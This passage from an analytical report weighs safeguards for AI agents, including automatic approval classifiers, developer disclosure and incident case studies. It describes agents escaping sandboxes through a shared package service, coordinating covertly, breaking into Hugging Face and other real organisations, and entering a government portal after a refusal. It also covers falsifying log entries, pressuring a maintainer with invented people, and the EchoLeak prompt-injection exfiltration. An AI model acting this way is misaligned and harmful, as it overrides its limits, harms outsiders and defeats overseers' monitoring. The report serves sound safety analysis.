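Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It missed 9.7 per cent of cases in which the agent overstepped the user's wishes and 0.7 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included deletion and tampering, the miss rate for injections rose to 9.8 per cent, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. They give no sample sizes for these tests.

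They also warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer never sees harmful actions inside the sandbox. They suggest monitoring the model's written reasoning as well, although this became less dependable for some 2026 models.

**Automatic approval in Claude Code.** Anthropic's March figures are more informative because they include sample sizes:

- The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work.
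- It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.
- It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to an outsider.

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to live use but the least precise. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

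Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. As a result, the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision, and most injected text never reaches it. A refund desk couldn't use this design unchanged, because the user's message may be the attack. In one of Anthropic's internal exercises, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send secret access keys to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have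 reliably stopped it.

*Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) reports second-hand on a test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which auto mode did much worse. Of 253 actions, 142 exceeded the agent's authority, and auto mode missed 115 of those (81 per cent). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions.

The test probes the boundary of the classifier's judgement, so its miss rate shouldn't replace the 17 per cent as an estimate for ordinary use. Only 91 of the 142 unauthorised actions seem to have reached the classifier. The other 51, nearly half of all the misses, belonged to categories that auto mode allows without a check, so a better classifier wouldn't have stopped them.

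**Comparison with human approval.** Whether these miss rates are acceptable depends partly on what people would have caught. Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March report, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They seem to look more closely at larger decisions, since they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented.

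Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's performance didn't decline.

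This is strong evidence that people who see many prompts are poor at catching rare dangers. The size of the gap is less certain for real work, because the testers had less reason to be careful with files that weren't their own. The experiment also doesn't compare false alarms. An employee who approves three large refunds a day, with the order price on the screen, might do much better than someone who approves hundreds of commands.

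Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so the auto mode figure could be lower because the system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

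Anthropic commissioned two outside companies to attack auto mode. One of them, Apollo Research, looked for ways past the classifier. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples it had already seen.

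Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent without the added safeguards, so the test shows how well the models resisted these attacks but can't show how much auto mode helped.

The effect of a reviewer is clearer in the results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 per cent. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate may differ.

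Anthropic considered the evidence strong enough to make auto mode the default for many users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the refund agent, this supports reviewing routine steps automatically, setting a fixed limit on payments, and having a person approve unusual ones.

### What other developers disclose

A company that buys an agent from another company may have much less information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues surveyed 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of information about each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items.

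| What the researchers looked for | Result among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Internal safety results | 25 disclose none |
| Testing by an outside party | 23 have no information; 3 document it |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 have one |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 document one |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 consumer agents document them |
| Detailed traces with visible reasoning | 10 provide them |
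| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 document one |

Business agents have the largest gaps, with 66 per cent of the safety items empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat-based agents. Their suppliers often publish certificates of compliance with general security standards instead. HubSpot, for example, states that an outside company carried out penetration testing (a simulated attack), but gives neither the method nor the results. A customer would struggle to tell from this whether the agent resists a malicious product description.

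Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is among the most autonomous agents in the survey. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it, although Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because the researchers didn't test the agents and a company may keep its security measures private. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but 23 per cent responded and only four made substantive comments. The survey also predates the 2026 reports on auto mode and Auto-review.

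Four of the 30 agents run on their own but have no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let customers stop their agents only all at once. If a shop's refund agent began paying false claims on such a platform, the shop would have to shut down all its agents to stop it. Twelve agents offer no usage monitoring or only warn users who reach a usage limit, so the shop might not learn of the false claims until it checked its accounts.

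## What incidents show about missing and failed safeguards

When an agent causes harm, investigators can work back from the damage to the safeguard that should have prevented it. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have public accounts detailed enough for this. In the 2025 case, researchers found a way to steal data through a Microsoft assistant. The four 2026 cases had no outside attacker. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute were training or testing agents that went beyond their tasks and acted against real organisations.

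### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. It can read whatever the employee can read, but it can't send email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security got data out of it anyway. Their attack began with an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal files and put confidential data into a web address in its reply. The recipient's software contacted that address automatically, so the data leaked without the recipient clicking anything.

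Microsoft had three safeguards against this:

- A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but it missed the email.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, but it didn't cover every kind of link.
- The browser could load content only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that could contact other sites.

The link filter and the list of sites were fixed rules, which most of the blueprints trust more than a classifier. They were predictable, but they didn't cover every case. Microsoft also had no barrier between outsiders' emails and internal files once both were in the model's prompt. Reddy and Gujral think such a barrier could have blocked the attack. One version they suggest, marking outside text and telling the model not to obey it, would be much weaker than the information-flow labels in FIDES.

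A formal policy would have helped only if its designers had counted loading an image as sending data. A team applying Meta's Rule of Two could also have missed this. Copilot read untrusted text and private data but had no email tool, so the team might have concluded that it had only two of the three risky properties.

Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May, and Aim published the details in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes some links and images from incoming email and reportedly offers options to exclude external messages from Copilot's context.

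The EchoLeak demonstration showed that the product could leak data, but Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the exploit against a customer. Reddy and Gujral nonetheless call it a real-world exploit. Its severity is also debatable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

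The same paper describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The test, ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could install software through an internal package service called Artifactory, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without its usual classifiers, production system prompts or Auto-review.

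The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, using login credentials that other people had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

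Many agents had tasks with no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. Making sure that tasks can be solved is therefore a safety measure as well as good test design.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the breach:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet.
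- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it without the flaws they had found.
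- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI discovered its part in the breach on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert. The discovery followed an alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which hadn't contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

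The agents got past the isolation that was in place. On 9 July, the network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, so the agent went through the package service instead. A reference monitor has to be impossible to bypass in this way.

Monitoring was also in place, and it worked in June. The failure came afterwards, when people who knew agents were misusing the service let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

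OpenAI now requires virtual machines and two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk tests. It has also expanded its use of models that monitor other models' reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

That last change most directly addresses the failure on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. But it could interrupt a lot of legitimate work if most alerts are false.

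OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, and that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both claims are plausible, but they concern an incident OpenAI had already studied in detail. OpenAI calls the Auto-review results preliminary and gives no false positive rate for either system. A page would have made no difference if the staff had again decided to let the test run.

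### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

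Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. In six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it carried on.
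- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- In another run, an internal research model broke into a company's web application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

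The earliest of these runs took place in April, but Anthropic didn't identify them until 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package, but only after it had run.

The test machines in this case were never isolated from the internet. Trying to load an outside web page from each machine before the tests began would probably have revealed the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular should also have monitored the tests live and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. The prompt didn't specify which systems were off limits, and its false statement about the internet gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

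Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and told the affected organisations four days later. It is expanding its monitoring and checking its suppliers more rigorously.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That seems fair for the run that stopped, but less so for the four that continued. Anthropic also says its usual safeguards would have blocked all this behaviour, but it doesn't report testing them on these runs.

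### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was assigned to research public spending on medicines. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), it requested certain data and was refused. It then got into an old Services Australia portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The data were totals and averages rather than individual records, and the government believes the agent didn't reach personal information.

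The intrusion happened in mid-June 2026. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training. It reported the intrusion 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws, which staff reportedly check once a day.

The agent needed some internet access for its research, so it couldn't have done the task in a sandbox without a connection. A policy engine could still have limited the agent to approved sites or paused it after the refusal. Live monitoring might have caught the intrusion much sooner. The portal's access controls also evidently failed to keep the agent out.

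OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this system allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access. That is much faster than a month, but the alarm did not prevent the intrusion.

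In November, the Australian government accepted all 15-plus recommendations from an urgent review. AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that, under legislation planned for 2027, a new regulator will independently evaluate models and be able to impose penalties. The government's statement doesn't define when a model is out of control. OpenAI may not be responsible for all of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays in Canberra too.

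### A test with a denominator

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of how often agents misbehave under particular conditions. The *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a challenge on a simulated network. The agents worked in virtual machines, but AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

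In ten runs (8.2 per cent), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was careful.

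The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was monitoring the test itself, and it was three days before AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI is adding live monitoring that can block actions, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but some agents broke the rules even when they had the right instructions.

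Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about 0.004 per cent, roughly 1/2,000 of AISI's rate. The difference doesn't measure relative safety, because Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations across a large collection of tests, while AISI counted every unsanctioned action on one difficult challenge. Neither figure estimates how often agents do these things in ordinary use.

### Missing safeguards and failed ones

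The table summarises the cases.

| Case | Isolation | Permissions | Monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No barrier between outside email and internal files; filters on outgoing data failed | Copilot could read everything the user could | Input classifier missed the email | Full fix after about four months |
| Hugging Face | In place, but agents got out through the package service | Many agents shared one credential until July | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Test continued after the first alert and resumed after partial repairs |
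| Anthropic's tests | Missing because of a misconfiguration | No limits on which systems to attack | No effective live monitoring; found after about three months | Tests stopped the same day; victims told four days later |
| Medicare | Agent could reach outside websites | No effective limit after the refusal | Found after about eight weeks | Agency told 30 days later |
| AISI's test | Virtual machines held; internet open on purpose | No instruction against targeting people | General monitoring raised an alert after three days | Runs stopped within about an hour |

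Blueprints are most useful where a safeguard was missing. Most of the six designs call for logging or monitoring, and several limit what an agent can reach. Teams that had followed them and checked the result would probably have closed Anthropic's open connection and watched AISI's test as it ran.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI left the classifiers off on purpose, because a test of a model's most dangerous capabilities would be of little use if a filter blocked them. But without classifiers, more depends on isolation and monitoring, and none of the three had strengthened those enough to compensate.

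Where a safeguard was present and failed, following a blueprint more closely might not have helped. OpenAI had a sandbox, network controls and monitoring before the breach. Its agents shared a credential, although the Australian agency and its partners advise giving each agent its own identity. OpenAI removed the credential on 6 July, but two days later agents set up a new message board using only the permissions they needed to install software. Separate identities would have made the agents easier to trace, but probably wouldn't have stopped them from communicating.

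The breach also shows that threat models can overlook harm to outsiders. Teams normally start with their own assets, but in all four cases from 2026 the agents acted against outsiders. The shop might never consider that its refund agent could attack a seller's website. Restricting the agent's outgoing connections would protect outsiders too.

The shop would also have to examine any service that its sandbox can reach. For example, if the shop lets the agent's Python code install packages from an internal server, that server becomes part of the sandbox's boundary. If several agents share the server, the shop should test whether they can use it to exchange messages. None of the six blueprints has a specific safeguard against this.

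### How far case reports can be trusted

Nobody knows how many similar incidents have gone unreported. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the victims it contacted had not noticed the incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. This count is a minimum, and it can't be converted to a rate without the total number of runs, which is not available.

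Companies can search their records for more cases. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the parliamentary committee that the company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found nothing similar involving Australian sites. That is reassuring only to the extent that the search could recognise such an intrusion.

Case reports also leave out most of the times a safeguard worked. If a policy engine blocks a thousand false refunds, nobody investigates, but one $10,000 payment that gets through may lead to a long report. OpenAI's readers only know that its network controls blocked a connection on 9 July because the agent later found another route. Counting how often each safeguard appears in incident reports would therefore make common safeguards look bad, even if they stopped nearly everything.

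The 2026 cases are limited evidence about a customer-service agent because of their test settings. The agents in the cyber tests were told to break into something, often with no legitimate way to succeed. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. A refund agent would probably be less likely to attack another company, but it would face dishonest customers, which these tests did not include.

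The companies involved wrote most of the accounts of these incidents. The Hugging Face case has the best outside evidence, because the victim published its own post-mortem, as Fortune (2026) reports, and METR and Redwood had direct access to transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates METR and Redwood could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They acknowledge that some of their editorial decisions were affected by concern that other companies might be discouraged from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

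Wijk and colleagues' findings differ from OpenAI's in two places. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Wijk and colleagues also found falsified entries, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but this matters because monitoring depends on an accurate trace.

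METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. That could help settle such disagreements. Australia's reporting rule should reveal more cases, but to calculate failure rates, the new regulator would also need to know how many runs ended without an incident and how many harmful actions the safeguards blocked.
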